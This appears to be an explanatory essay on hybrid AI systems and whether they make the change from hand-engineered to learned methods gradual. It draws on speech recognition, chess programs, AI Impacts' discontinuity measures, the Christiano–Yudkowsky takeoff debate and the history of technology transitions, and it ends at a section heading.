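# Hybrid AI systems between hand-engineering and general learning methods, and whether they make the change gradual

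## What a hybrid system is, and three meanings of a gradual change

A hybrid AI system combines parts that people designed by hand for one domain with parts trained on data. Many well-known systems passed through this stage. Engineers put neural networks inside speech recognisers that still depended on hidden Markov models (statistical models of how one speech sound follows another). AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined trained networks with inputs that its designers had chosen from knowledge of the game. The chess program Stockfish runs a search that programmers wrote and uses a small neural network to score the positions it reaches. The question is whether this stage turns the change from engineered to general methods into a series of small steps, or only changes when the jump happens.

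In an *engineered system*, people use knowledge of the domain to design the main parts and decide what each one does. A clear example is the classical speech recogniser, which *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) divides into four parts: a stage that turns the audio signal into acoustic features, an acoustic model that relates those features to speech sounds, a language model that scores sequences of words, and a search that combines the scores and picks a sentence. The recogniser also relied on phoneme inventories, pronunciation dictionaries, methods for handling different recording conditions, and elaborate training schedules.

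A *learned component* is a part that gets its behaviour from training on data or from self-play (games a program plays against itself) instead of from rules written by a programmer. An engineered system becomes a *hybrid system* when it gains an important learned component but keeps at least one part that people made by hand for the domain. A *general method* is a learning or search method that works in many domains with little change. In a *fully learned system*, one trained model does the work that separate hand-designed parts used to do. The *handover* is the whole change in a domain, from the first useful learned component to the removal of the hand-made parts.

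Speech researchers use "hybrid" more narrowly, for a recogniser in which a neural network replaces the Gaussian mixtures (sums of bell curves that describe how each sound tends to appear in the audio) while the hidden Markov model stays. Much of the handmade work stays too. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) mentions the pronunciation dictionary, which people write and make mistakes in. The Gaussian mixtures already took their parameters from data, so on a strict reading the classical recogniser was a hybrid before it had a neural network. The network changed how much of the work the learned parts did.

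"Fully learned" is also a matter of degree, because some design choices always remain. The speech literature calls it "end-to-end", and Prabhavalkar and colleagues list eight things that people might mean by the term. These include a single model with no separate acoustic and language parts, joint training of all parameters towards one objective, training from scratch without help from an earlier system, and doing without pronunciation dictionaries. A recogniser can meet some of these criteria without meeting them all. It may be one network trained under one objective and still output word fragments that a separate procedure selected beforehand. Its designers may also have built in the rule that the text must advance in step with the audio, which another design would learn from examples. Even the survey's general notation for end-to-end models starts with sound already converted into frames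 of numbers, such as log-mel features, whose frequency scale people fitted to human hearing.

### Where a learned part can sit

Two ideas from game programs are useful here, tree search and the evaluation function. A chess program has to choose a move whose consequences lie many turns ahead. In a tree search, it generates every legal move from the current position, then every reply, then every reply to those, forming a tree of positions. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead already gives about 810,000 positions, and the program cannot search all the way to the end of the game. It therefore stops at some depth and applies an *evaluation function*, a formula that turns a position into a number. A crude one counts a pawn as 1, a knight as 3 and a rook as 5, and subtracts the opponent's total from the program's own. The program then carries the numbers back up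 the tree, taking the highest where it has the move and the lowest where the opponent has it. Suppose move A allows replies worth +3 and −5, while move B allows replies worth +1 and 0. The opponent would answer A with the reply worth −5, so the program plays B, even though A could lead to the position with the highest score. Search and evaluation can partly make up for each other. For example, a formula that doesn't account for threats to the queen does less harm if the program searches one move deeper, to the position where the queen has been captured and no longer counts.

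A trained model can score the candidates that a hand-written search produces. The neural network in Stockfish does this, as does the neural acoustic model in a speech recogniser. This is the easiest swap because the old formula and the new network both output a number, so the rest of the program can stay the same.

It can also guide the search, by rating how promising each branch is before the program explores it. Mistakes do more harm here, because the program never returns to a branch that the guide has ruled out, whereas a wrong score on one position may stop mattering when the program compares it with others.

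People can also hand-engineer a model's input. A *hand-made feature* is a quantity that people chose and coded as input to a model, such as the number of liberties (adjacent empty points) of a group of Go stones. A network that takes only such features as input starts with a good deal of human knowledge but has no access to anything the features leave out. Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement in speech recognition, called the tandem approach, in which the network supplies extra features to the older statistical model.

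The least visible connection between the older recogniser and the network is through the training labels. To train an acoustic network frame by frame, engineers need to know which sound each short slice of audio contains, but transcripts give the words without their timing. The older recogniser can use the transcript to compute the most probable alignment of sounds to slices, and the network then trains on that alignment. Networks can also be trained without such initial alignments. The finished system may run without the older recogniser's Gaussian mixtures, even though they were used to produce its training labels. Whether the hand-made part is gone therefore depends on whether one looks at the running system or at its history.

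### Three meanings of gradual

People who call a handover gradual may mean any of three things, none of which implies another. Performance may rise without a jump. The learned share of the system may grow step by step, as engineers replace one part after another. Or use may spread slowly, so that years pass between the first good system and the day most people depend on one.

A hypothetical machine reads handwritten postcodes in five hand-built stages and gets 10% of them wrong. Engineers replace one stage a year with a trained network. For four years errors fall by half a percentage point a year, as they had before, because the remaining hand-built stage, which cuts the line of ink into separate digits, prevents most of the improvement the other four could bring. In the fifth year the engineers replace that stage too, and errors drop from 8% to 2%. Performance jumps even though the learned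 share of the machine has grown in five even steps. If sorting offices then take fifteen years to buy the machine, its use still spreads slowly.

Suppose a rival firm replaces all five stages over a weekend with a single network that gets 7.5% wrong, in line with the earlier trend. Performance still improves smoothly, but the learned share of the system has gone from nothing to nearly everything in two days. If the rival sells postcode reading as an online service, every customer has the new system on Monday.

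*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a case outside computing that resembles the postcode machine. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when Alcock and Brown flew across at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving gradually since 1903, but this didn't affect the record until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to fly that far, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships. Small improvements in the parts can therefore produce a leap in the result when the result counts only past some threshold.

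New software can spread slowly even when it is easy to copy, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts is a nonprofit that studies the future of AI, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). Anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of machines at once, but the machines' owners are in no hurry to switch because they already have one that is only slightly worse. A good hybrid may slow the spread of its successor in the same way, since users would have less to gain from switching.

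Forecasters have run into the same ambiguity when arguing about "takeoff", their word for the arrival of very powerful AI. The forum post *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* (2020) separates three ideas: a break from the earlier curve, a steep curve, and a short time on the calendar. Another post, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), points out that a function can be continuous without being gradual, since a curve with no breaks can still go nearly straight up. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth change may even take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

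### Elo, word error rate and the size of a jump

For games the usual measure of performance is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. If a player stands *d* points above the opponent, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. For *d* = 100, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64: the stronger player should take 64 points from 100 games. Only the difference matters, so a lead of 100 points predicts the same score between beginners as between champions. But equal steps in Elo are unequal steps in score. A program that gains 100 points a year against an opponent who stands still goes from 50% to 64%, 76%, 85% and 91%, which is a straight line on one scale and a flattening curve on the other.

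The ratings of the best chess programs have climbed rather evenly, including around the time they passed the human champion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Russell and Norvig plotted these ratings from 1965 onwards in the first edition of their AI textbook, published in 1995, and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov that year was a press sensation, but *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, reports that the best ratings on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress at the earlier rate between 1984 and 2018.

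In speech recognition, the *word error rate* is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "the red boat left the harbour at noon", which is eight words, and the recogniser prints "the bread boat left harbour at noon today", then "bread" is wrong, the second "the" is missing and "today" is an insertion, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. Researchers often quote improvements in relative terms, so a fall from 20% to 15%, which is five percentage points, is a 25% relative reduction. Prabhavalkar and colleagues credit deep learning with a relative reduction of more than 50% over about a decade, which means the error rate more than halved, but not necessarily at a steady pace.

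A *jump* is a gain beyond the earlier trend, and AI Impacts states its size in years of progress at the earlier rate:

jump = (new result − trend value) / earlier yearly gain

For the invented postcode machine, errors had been falling by 0.5 points a year and stood at 8% in the fourth year, so the trend value for the fifth year was 7.5%. The machine reached 2%, which is 5.5 points ahead of the trend, so the jump is 5.5/0.5 = 11 years. (Where lower is better, as with errors, one subtracts the new value from the trend value.) AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The trend would have brought it to 610, so the jump is 190/2 = 95 years.

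AI Impacts notes jumps of more than ten years and classes those of a hundred or more as large. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the 1919 flight at 351 years, treating it as a way of carrying a military load across the ocean. The measure subtracts the years since the last record, so a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress in a day does not count as having jumped. The measure also breaks down where earlier progress was zero, because it would divide the gain by zero; AI Impacts sets such first steps aside as a separate matter.

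The answer also depends on where the analyst starts the trend and which scale they use. Suppose the best speech recogniser on a test had a word error rate of 34% in 1990, 30% in 1997 and 24% in 2000, and a new system reaches 14% in 2001. The analyst could start the trend in 1990, or in 1997, when progress picked up. In either case, they could use the error rate itself, its logarithm (so that every halving counts the same), or its reciprocal (which gives still more weight to gains at low error).

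| Scale | Jump, trend from 1997 | Jump, trend from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4.0 years | 9.0 years |
| Logarithm of error rate | 6.2 years | 14.5 years |
| Reciprocal of error rate | 9.7 years | 23.3 years |

The same four numbers can give anything from an ordinary good year to more than two decades of progress at once. There are reasons to prefer some cells. Going from 50% errors to 49% is surely easier than going from 2% to 1%, which is a reason not to use the raw rate. AI Impacts also treats a clear change of pace as the start of a new trend, though usually only from the third point on, which would favour 1997 if the yearly figures in between supported it. These are still judgements, and someone who wants a big or small jump can usually find a defensible method that produces it.

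In real cases too, the size of a jump depends on how it is measured. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in labelling photographs, got 16.4% of images wrong, while every earlier entrant had missed at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at 3 years using the raw error rate, 4 using its logarithm and 6 using its reciprocal. The contest had run for only two years by then, so there was barely a trend to compare it with. The choice of curve can matter far more than the choice of scale did for AlexNet. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, but Grace gets 11 to 13 years if they were following a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Land speed records contain no jumps of more than ten years when AI Impacts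 fits one straight line to all of them, but four such jumps when it fits several shorter lines.

For this reason AI Impacts reserves "robust" for jumps that clearly depart from a well-established trend. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, and only 20 met this standard. The group had specifically looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Even a steady trend can show a jump without showing its cause. The Swedish chess ratings have one noticeable jump, which AI Impacts dates to 2008 and estimates at four years of progress (elsewhere it gives 2007 and a little over five years). A strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at that time. But the association that keeps the ratings also moved some programs to a faster computer with more memory, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. Under the Elo formula, a 120-point advantage gives an expected score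 of about two thirds. Separating the effect of a better program from that of a better computer requires changing only the program while keeping the hardware fixed. An experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and measures the difference is called an *ablation*, and it is the most direct way to find out how much the learned part of a hybrid contributes.

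## Theoretical reasons to expect small steps or a jump

The best-known argument for small steps is about AI as a whole. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to develop than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, somebody builds the worse version first. If that version is nearly as useful, the world has already changed a good deal by the time the better one arrives. He therefore forecasts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (At present a doubling takes about 25 years.) He is far from certain of this, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

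The argument also applies to hybrids. A hybrid is a worse version of the fully learned system, but it's easier to build, because people already know how to make the hand-made parts, and its users get some of the benefit years earlier. To conclude that the handover will be gradual, one must also assume that the hybrid does a decent share of the work, that engineers can replace the hand-made parts one at a time, and that each replacement noticeably improves the whole while other hand-made parts are still in place.

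### How much a nearly complete system can do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects an abrupt takeoff, and he went through Christiano's essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that worse versions of a technology come first. But he objects that anyone who looks hard enough can find a precursor to anything, and it may not be the kind needed to conclude that takeoff will be gradual. For example, an hour before physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a nuclear pile, they had a pile that very nearly sustained one. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

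The share of the technology that a precursor contains is a poor guide to how well it works. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas needn't have 95% of the ability, or even 10% of the effect on the world. Yudkowsky asks which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions, implying that none did. He also cites AlphaGo, which in his view added little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go. His main example is the chimpanzee, which by his reckoning has at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet.

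Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so it could have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at both. Alexander compares this to a company that has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its products keep getting better but it sells almost none of them, until the chief executive notices and sales go from near zero to millions overnight. AI companies, by contrast, care a great deal whether their products are useful, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, somebody will probably have made it already.

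Yudkowsky grants that this should alter the curve somewhat, but he doesn't think it makes the curve smooth. He argues that natural selection got from apes to humans by adding rather few genes, so there must be some designs that a small change can improve greatly and very broadly, and engineers could find one too. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano replies, based on the record of large industries, that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work. He adds that the more people have already searched a field such as machine learning or semiconductors, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot of effort.

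Rob Bensinger, who took part in a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, found this puzzling because whether a far better algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, which a record of modest first inventions can't change. That's true, but the record can still be evidence about whether one exists. If such algorithms were common and easy to find, researchers in crowded fields should have found more of them by now. The record is much weaker evidence against a single rare one.

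Like the sales department in this exchange, a hand-made part that everyone takes for granted could hold back a hybrid system whose other parts have been improving for years. Christiano's argument makes this unlikely where several well-funded teams compete on the same measure. It's more plausible where a few people maintain an old program and nobody has checked how much each part limits its performance.

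Progress can also be smooth on one measure and abrupt on the one people care about. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal publishes a paper about a benchmark gain. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Only later does someone find the right scale and see that the growth rate never changed. A learned component inside a hybrid could improve in the same way. Its developers would see steady progress, while customers would see no change until the component was good enough to work without the hand-made part.

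### Replacing one part at a time

The classical speech recogniser and the chess program both have parts that do separate jobs and exchange data in a known format. People can therefore replace one part at a time, but a replacement may not improve the system, because the other parts have been adjusted over the years to the faults of the old one, and those adjustments remain.

In an invented example, a machine misreads 100 of every 1,000 handwritten digits, and 60 of those are 7s that it reads as 1s. A programmer adds a rule that changes suspicious 1s to 7s, which corrects 50 of the mistakes and leaves 50. Engineers then replace the reader with a neural network that misreads only 40 digits, but they keep the rule. Most of the suspicious 1s now really are 1s, so the rule makes 30 correct readings wrong. The machine makes 70 errors, 20 more than it did with the worse reader. When someone later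 deletes the rule, the errors drop to 40.

An engineer who looked only at the total after the first swap would have concluded that neural networks were no good at reading digits. The network made the improvement possible from the day it went in, but the improvement became visible only after the removal of a second part that nobody had thought was related.

A related difficulty is that some of the advantage of a fully learned system may come from training all its parts together towards one goal. Replacing parts one at a time would then never produce that advantage, however good each new part is. It would appear only when someone trained the whole system at once, perhaps a rival who never had the old system and so has no reason to move in small steps.

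Commercial pressure doesn't always help either. It gives engineers a reason to make any swap that pays for itself. If the first swap makes the product worse, or raises costs without improving it, a firm may reasonably decline to make it, even if the fourth swap would have repaid the cost of the first three many times over.

### A toy model of four stages

The effect of the parts not yet replaced is easiest to see with numbers. The following model is only an illustration. A system has four hand-made stages, each stage succeeds 90% of the time, and the whole succeeds only if all four do. If the stages fail independently of each other, the whole succeeds with probability

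0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or 65.6% of the time. Engineers then replace the stages with learned ones that succeed 99% of the time. If they do this one by one, the success rate goes to 72.2%, 79.4%, 87.3% and 96.1%. The steps are 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 and 8.7 points. If they replace all four together, it's a single step of 30 points. On these assumptions hybrids do turn a jump into a staircase.

Even these steps are unequal. Each swap multiplies the success rate by 1.1, so later swaps add slightly more to it than earlier ones. The difference is large if we count failures, as speech researchers do. The first swap removes 19% of the failures, and the last removes 69% of those still left.

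Now suppose each stage is as reliable as before, but the stages don't fail independently. Every hand-made stage fails on the same tenth of the inputs, the smudged ones, and every learned stage fails on the worst tenth of those. The original system succeeds 90% of the time. Replacing three of the four stages doesn't improve that, because the remaining hand-made stage still fails on every smudged input. Replacing the fourth raises the success rate to 99%.

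Unequal stages can have nearly the same effect. Suppose failures are again independent, but three stages start with a 97% success rate and the fourth with only 60%. Each learned replacement succeeds 99% of the time, as before.

| Stages replaced | Equal stages, independent failures | Equal stages, same failures | One weak stage, replaced last | One weak stage, replaced first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
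| 0 | 65.6% | 90% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 72.2% | 90% | 55.9% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 79.4% | 90% | 57.0% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 90% | 58.2% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 99% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

With one weak stage, there is a jump of more than 35 points whatever the engineers do. The order they choose determines whether it comes at the beginning or the end of the handover, so in this case the hybrids only change when the jump happens.

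Engineers who want a better product will replace the weakest part first if they can, which is the sales-department argument again. A late jump therefore requires a weak part that is hard to replace or that nobody has recognised as weak. It's quite plausible that a weak part would be hard to replace. People tend to build a part by hand because they don't yet know how to get a system to learn it, and they may not find out for a long time.

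The second is plausible too, because testing one part at a time, as single-part ablations do, can mislead. Suppose an engineer is working on the system whose stages all fail on the same smudged inputs. To find out how much one stage matters, she replaces it with a perfect version, and the success rate stays at 90%. She gets the same result with each of the other three. She might conclude that no stage is worth improving, yet replacing all four together cuts the failures by nine tenths.

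The limiting stage may also lie outside the software. Yudkowsky uses this point against the economic forecast in his reply to Christiano. He points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good, because design is no longer what delays vaccines, and that a self-driving car adds nothing to output while regulators keep it off the road. On his view, AI could improve greatly for years with hardly any effect on economic growth, until some system became powerful enough to get around the obstacles. He may be right, but this is a claim about how AI's effects spread, and laboratory tests could still show steady progress in performance throughout.

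The model also assumes that each learned stage already performs at 99% when engineers install it. If the weak stage's replacement started at 61% and improved by a couple of points a year, the jump in the fourth column would become a gradual change. Removing a bottleneck causes a jump in performance only if the new part is far better than the old one as soon as engineers adopt it. That can happen if they wait until the part is ready before adopting it, or if it's useless below some threshold.

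### Built-in knowledge and the bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), thinks hand-made parts do more harm than the fixed rate of failure considered so far. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of the domain into the program, which is satisfying and helps at first. In the long run, progress levels off and the built-in knowledge even holds researchers back. The breakthrough then comes from people who take the opposite approach and use search and learning to exploit ever cheaper computing.

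If that's right, a hybrid's hand-made parts give good results while data and computing power are scarce, and those results give developers a reason to keep the parts after they've become a hindrance. Removing them should hurt at first and help later, once the learned part has enough to learn from.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved rather than disappeared. Image recognition, a major success of deep learning, used convolutional networks, which people had designed to recognise a thing wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also wanted the comparison to count everything each approach requires, including computing. He and Sutton disagree less than their titles suggest, since Sutton's essay mentions that modern vision networks keep convolution and some built-in invariances. But Brooks's point affects what "removing the hand-made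 parts" can mean. Replacing a hand-written rule with a carefully chosen network design makes the human contribution more general, but may not make it much smaller.

Sutton picked his examples because they fit, and four successes don't show that built-in knowledge always becomes an obstacle. He also doesn't say how abrupt the change is. He describes a steep curve crossing one that is levelling off, which can happen without a jump.

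Suppose the best hand-made system succeeds 66% of the time and gains a point a year, while a new method starts at 50% and gains five points a year. The new method catches up after four years, at 70%. The better of the two success rates each year is 66, 67, 68, 69, 70, 75, 80. It never jumps, but after the fourth year it rises five times as fast. There's good reason to expect new ideas to change the rate of progress more than its level, because the first version of a new idea is usually crude and needs many small improvements to become competitive. Software may be a partial exception, since it takes less work to turn an idea into a running program.

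Even this crossing counts as a jump by the AI Impacts measure. The old trend would have reached 71% in the fifth year and the record is 75%, so the jump equals four years of progress at the old rate. If the field holds its contest only every second year, the first result after the crossing is 80%, when the old trend would have reached 72%, and the jump is eight years. An observer who had also been testing the new method while it was losing would have expected the crossing.

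Hybrids can affect such a crossing in two ways. They make a learned method commercially useful while it's still too weak to run the whole system, which brings in money and data and lets it improve in public. For example, a chess network that can't choose good moves by itself can still be useful for scoring positions in a search. A good hybrid also raises the standard that the fully learned system has to beat, which postpones the crossing and makes the learned system look like a failure for longer.

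### Hybrids in older technologies

Carmakers went through a similar change when they moved from the carburettor, in which the air flowing into the engine draws the fuel in with it, to electronic fuel injection, which sprays in a measured amount. Some carburettor makers built hybrids of the two along the way. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, proposed that such products might be a way of learning, and not only a symptom of a firm that can't let go of the past, as people often see them. They tested this on the population of carburettor manufacturers during the change.

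Furr and Snow found that firms that developed hybrids used what they learned from the new technology to improve their current one, which they call a spillback. Firms whose hybrids performed better also went on to make better products in the new generation, which they call a spillforward. The hybrids may not fully explain these benefits, because firms choose whether to build one, and a firm with good engineers is likely to make both a good hybrid and a good injection system.

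If the benefits are real, they have opposite effects on the size of a jump. Spillbacks make it smaller by raising the old technology's performance just before the handover, while spillforwards make it larger by giving the new products a better start. The study follows firms, and either a firm or the best available product can change smoothly while the other jumps. For AI, the study is most directly relevant to the second premise, that a mixture can lead to the new technology, as it evidently did for some carburettor makers.

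Other hybrids have delayed the change to a new technology or stayed in use instead of giving way to it. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Hybrid Technologies*, Furr says Kodak adapted its photo printers and gained a few more years before digital printing took over. He also describes Intel's response to RISC, a rival chip design that used simpler instructions and ran faster. MIPS Computer Systems introduced a RISC chip in 1984. In 1995 Intel brought out a Pentium that combined features of RISC with its own more complex design, and most computers kept using that combination rather than moving to a pure successor. The hybrid was where this change ended, so a forecaster who assumed it was a step towards a full replacement would have predicted a further change that hasn't happened.

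Hybrids may also affect how fast customers adopt a new technology. Furr observes that many drivers of electric cars had earlier owned a Toyota Prius, which has both a petrol engine and an electric motor. The Prius may have got them used to the idea, or the people who buy a Prius may be the people who would have bought an electric car anyway. *Blocking and Bridging*, a conference paper on hybrids in technology transitions, finds that a firm has to introduce its hybrid early whether it wants to hinder the transition or help it.

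A firm can also respond to a new technology by improving the old one without borrowing from the new one. Furr and Snow, in *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, list this among the usual responses, along with building hybrids and retreating to a niche where the old technology is still better. Economists call it the *sailing ship effect*, after the belief that shipbuilders greatly improved sailing ships in the nineteenth century because steamships threatened them. *The “Sailing-ship Effect” as a Technological Principle* defines it as improvement that people deliberately seek in the old technology as the new one emerges.

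Studies disagree about whether the sailing ship effect, in which competition from a new technology spurs improvements in an old one, actually occurs. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two cases that others had treated as model examples and found the effect in neither. He concluded that it is probably rare, if it occurs at all. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, used figures and a review of maritime history to re-examine sailing ships and didn't find the effect there either. However, a new statistical analysis published in 2023 did find it in the same ships, and patent records suggest a temporary effect in the car industry as new kinds of propulsion emerged.

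One problem is that the definition requires a motive. Sailing ships could have improved while steam was spreading because their builders felt threatened, because the builders borrowed ideas from steamships, or because sailing ships were already improving. All three would produce the same rising curve. If hand-made AI systems improved shortly before learned ones replaced them, the same three explanations are possible, and the timing alone can't show which is right. The motive doesn't affect the size of the jump, though, because any late improvement in the old systems reduces the lead of the new ones.

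### Predictions to test

History is poor evidence here when each side picks its own cases, which Alexander calls "reference class tennis". Christiano cites chess programs as an example of steady progress and Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo as an example of a break, although both play board games and have search at the centre of the program. Yudkowsky also expects AI systems that redesign themselves to cause an explosion of ability. Christiano answers that systems mediocre at this will come before systems that are great at it. Recognisers and chess engines don't redesign themselves, so their history can't settle that question, though it can test several narrower ones.

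If the staircase model is right, replacing one component while keeping the others fixed should bring a clear gain. If the other components limit performance, even a much better component will improve the whole system only slightly until the neighbouring components change too. A very large gain from an early replacement is also possible, and would suggest that the engineers replaced a weak stage first.

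Comparing whole systems can show how the fully learned ones started out. Crossing curves predict that they were worse than the hybrids for some years, while published results showed them catching up. Yudkowsky's thresholds predict that their precursors did little of the job, and then one system did nearly all of it.

Removing the hand-made parts of a hybrid system tests Sutton's claim. If he is right, removal should lower performance when data and computing are scarce, and raise it when they are plentiful. If removal makes little difference at any scale, the parts neither helped nor hindered much. If it brings a large gain at once, the hand-made part was a bottleneck, and it would be useful to know how long anyone could have had the same gain by removing it.

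If a hybrid keeps up with fully learned rivals for many years, as Intel's chips kept up with RISC chips, its hand-engineered part can't be limiting its performance much. Services that already run a hybrid should adopt its successor sooner than other services if hybrids prepare users for what comes next, but later if a good hybrid removes the reason to switch.

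## Swapping the acoustic model inside a speech recogniser

Between 2009 and 2012, researchers at several laboratories replaced the Gaussian mixtures in working speech recognisers with deep neural networks and left most of the rest unchanged. This is almost the experiment needed to test the staircase model.

### The parts of an engineered recogniser

*Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) describes a recogniser that the University of Cambridge built for telephone calls. In a 2002 evaluation held by NIST, the US standards institute, the recogniser had the lowest word error rate of any entrant, 23.9%.

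The recogniser takes a slice of sound every 10 milliseconds and reduces it to 39 numbers, the acoustic features. Twelve describe the shape of the spectrum and one describes the energy. The other 26 describe how fast those 13 are changing and how fast that rate is itself changing. The designers discarded frequencies below 125 and above 3,800 hertz, because a telephone line weakens them so much that often only noise is left. They also stretched or squeezed each speaker's frequency scale to correct for differences in vocal tract length. On one test, this adjustment alone reduced the word error rate from 42.1% to 38.0%.

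The next part is a set of states. The vowel in "man" differs slightly from the vowel in "cat" because of the sounds around it, so the recogniser models each sound together with the one before and the one after, a unit called a *triphone*. A triphone usually has three states, for its beginning, middle and end. A language with 40 sounds could have 64,000 triphones and so 192,000 states, most of them too rare to learn from. The engineers therefore use a decision tree of phonetic questions, such as whether the next sound is nasal, to merge states that should sound alike. Cambridge's experiments used about 6,000 merged states. The hidden Markov model represents timing with the probabilities that the speaker stays in the same state or moves on from one slice to the next. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser observes only the sound.

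Each state has its own Gaussian mixture, with 28 bell curves in Cambridge's best configuration. The mixture gives p(sound | state), which is how probable these 39 numbers would be if the speaker were in that state. A pronunciation dictionary lists the sounds of each word, often with several variants. A language model gives the probability of each word from the few words before it. Finally, the decoder searches for the sentence *w* that maximises

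p(w) × p(x | w)

where *x* is the whole recording. The first factor comes from the language model. The second is approximately the product, along the best path of states *q* that fits the sentence, of

p(q_t | q_{t−1}) × p(x_t | q_t)

for every slice *t*. The mixtures supply only p(x_t | q_t), and the decoder would work equally well with that number from another source.

Engineers had been improving these parts for years, usually by a few percentage points at a time. On one of Cambridge's test sets, a better transformation of the features cut the error rate from 35.1% to 33.3%. Training the mixtures to avoid wrong sounds, not just to fit the data, then cut it to 30.1%.

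### Making the network's output fit the decoder

A neural network trained as a classifier produces the reverse of what the decoder needs. Given a slice of sound, it outputs p(state | sound), a probability for every state, and these add up to 1. Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

The network doesn't provide p(sound), but this is the same for every state at a given slice. It multiplies the score of every candidate sentence by the same amount, so it can't affect which one wins, and engineers leave it out. The decoder can then use

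score = p(state | sound) / p(state)

where p(state), the prior, is simply the share of training slices that belong to that state.

Suppose the network gives state A a probability of 0.30 and state B a probability of 0.40 for one slice. State A accounts for 10% of the training slices and state B for 40%. Dividing each probability by the state's share of the training slices gives A a score of 0.30/0.10 = 3.0 and B a score of 0.40/0.40 = 1.0. A scores higher even though the network gave B the higher probability, because the sound tripled A's probability and left B's unchanged.

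The division matters because the decoder already accounts for how common each state is, through the language model and the transition probabilities. Without the division, a state's frequency would be counted twice, and the error would compound with each slice. If ten slices in a row had these probabilities, the undivided outputs would favour B by about 18 to 1, whereas the divided scores would favour A by 59,049 to 1.

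Silence is the usual example of a very common state. Dahl, Yu and colleagues found the division very important when training recordings contained long silences (*Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*). Hinton, Deng and colleagues report that it makes little difference on some other tasks (*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, 2012).

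### The hybrids of around 1990

The hybrid design existed well before 2009. Schlüter (2017), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, credits it to Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan, citing their 1993 work, and Dahl and colleagues date the first such systems to the late 1980s and early 1990s. In those systems, the network already predicted hidden Markov model states from a window of sound, and the rest of the recogniser did the decoding.

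Hinton and colleagues blame the limited success of these hybrids on hardware and training methods. Researchers could train a network with one hidden layer (one layer of computing units between input and output), but not one with many layers on a large amount of speech. A single layer didn't improve accuracy enough to displace the mixtures. The mixtures were also easy to fit, and engineers could spread their training over a cluster of computers, whereas slow training was one of the main obstacles for networks. Researchers were still experimenting with a neural hybrid on telephone speech at a 1996 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University, according to ISIP, a speech research group. But the main practical use of networks in those years was to supply extra features in tandem systems.

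This supports Yudkowsky's point that a precursor can contain most of the ideas and have little of the effect. The 1993 hybrid already had the network, the conversion and the decoder, but hybrids took about seventeen more years to clearly beat the mixtures on a large vocabulary. It's less clear that anyone could have shortened the wait, because hybrids also needed much faster computers, which speech researchers couldn't have produced through better ideas about speech.

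### Phone recognition and voice search

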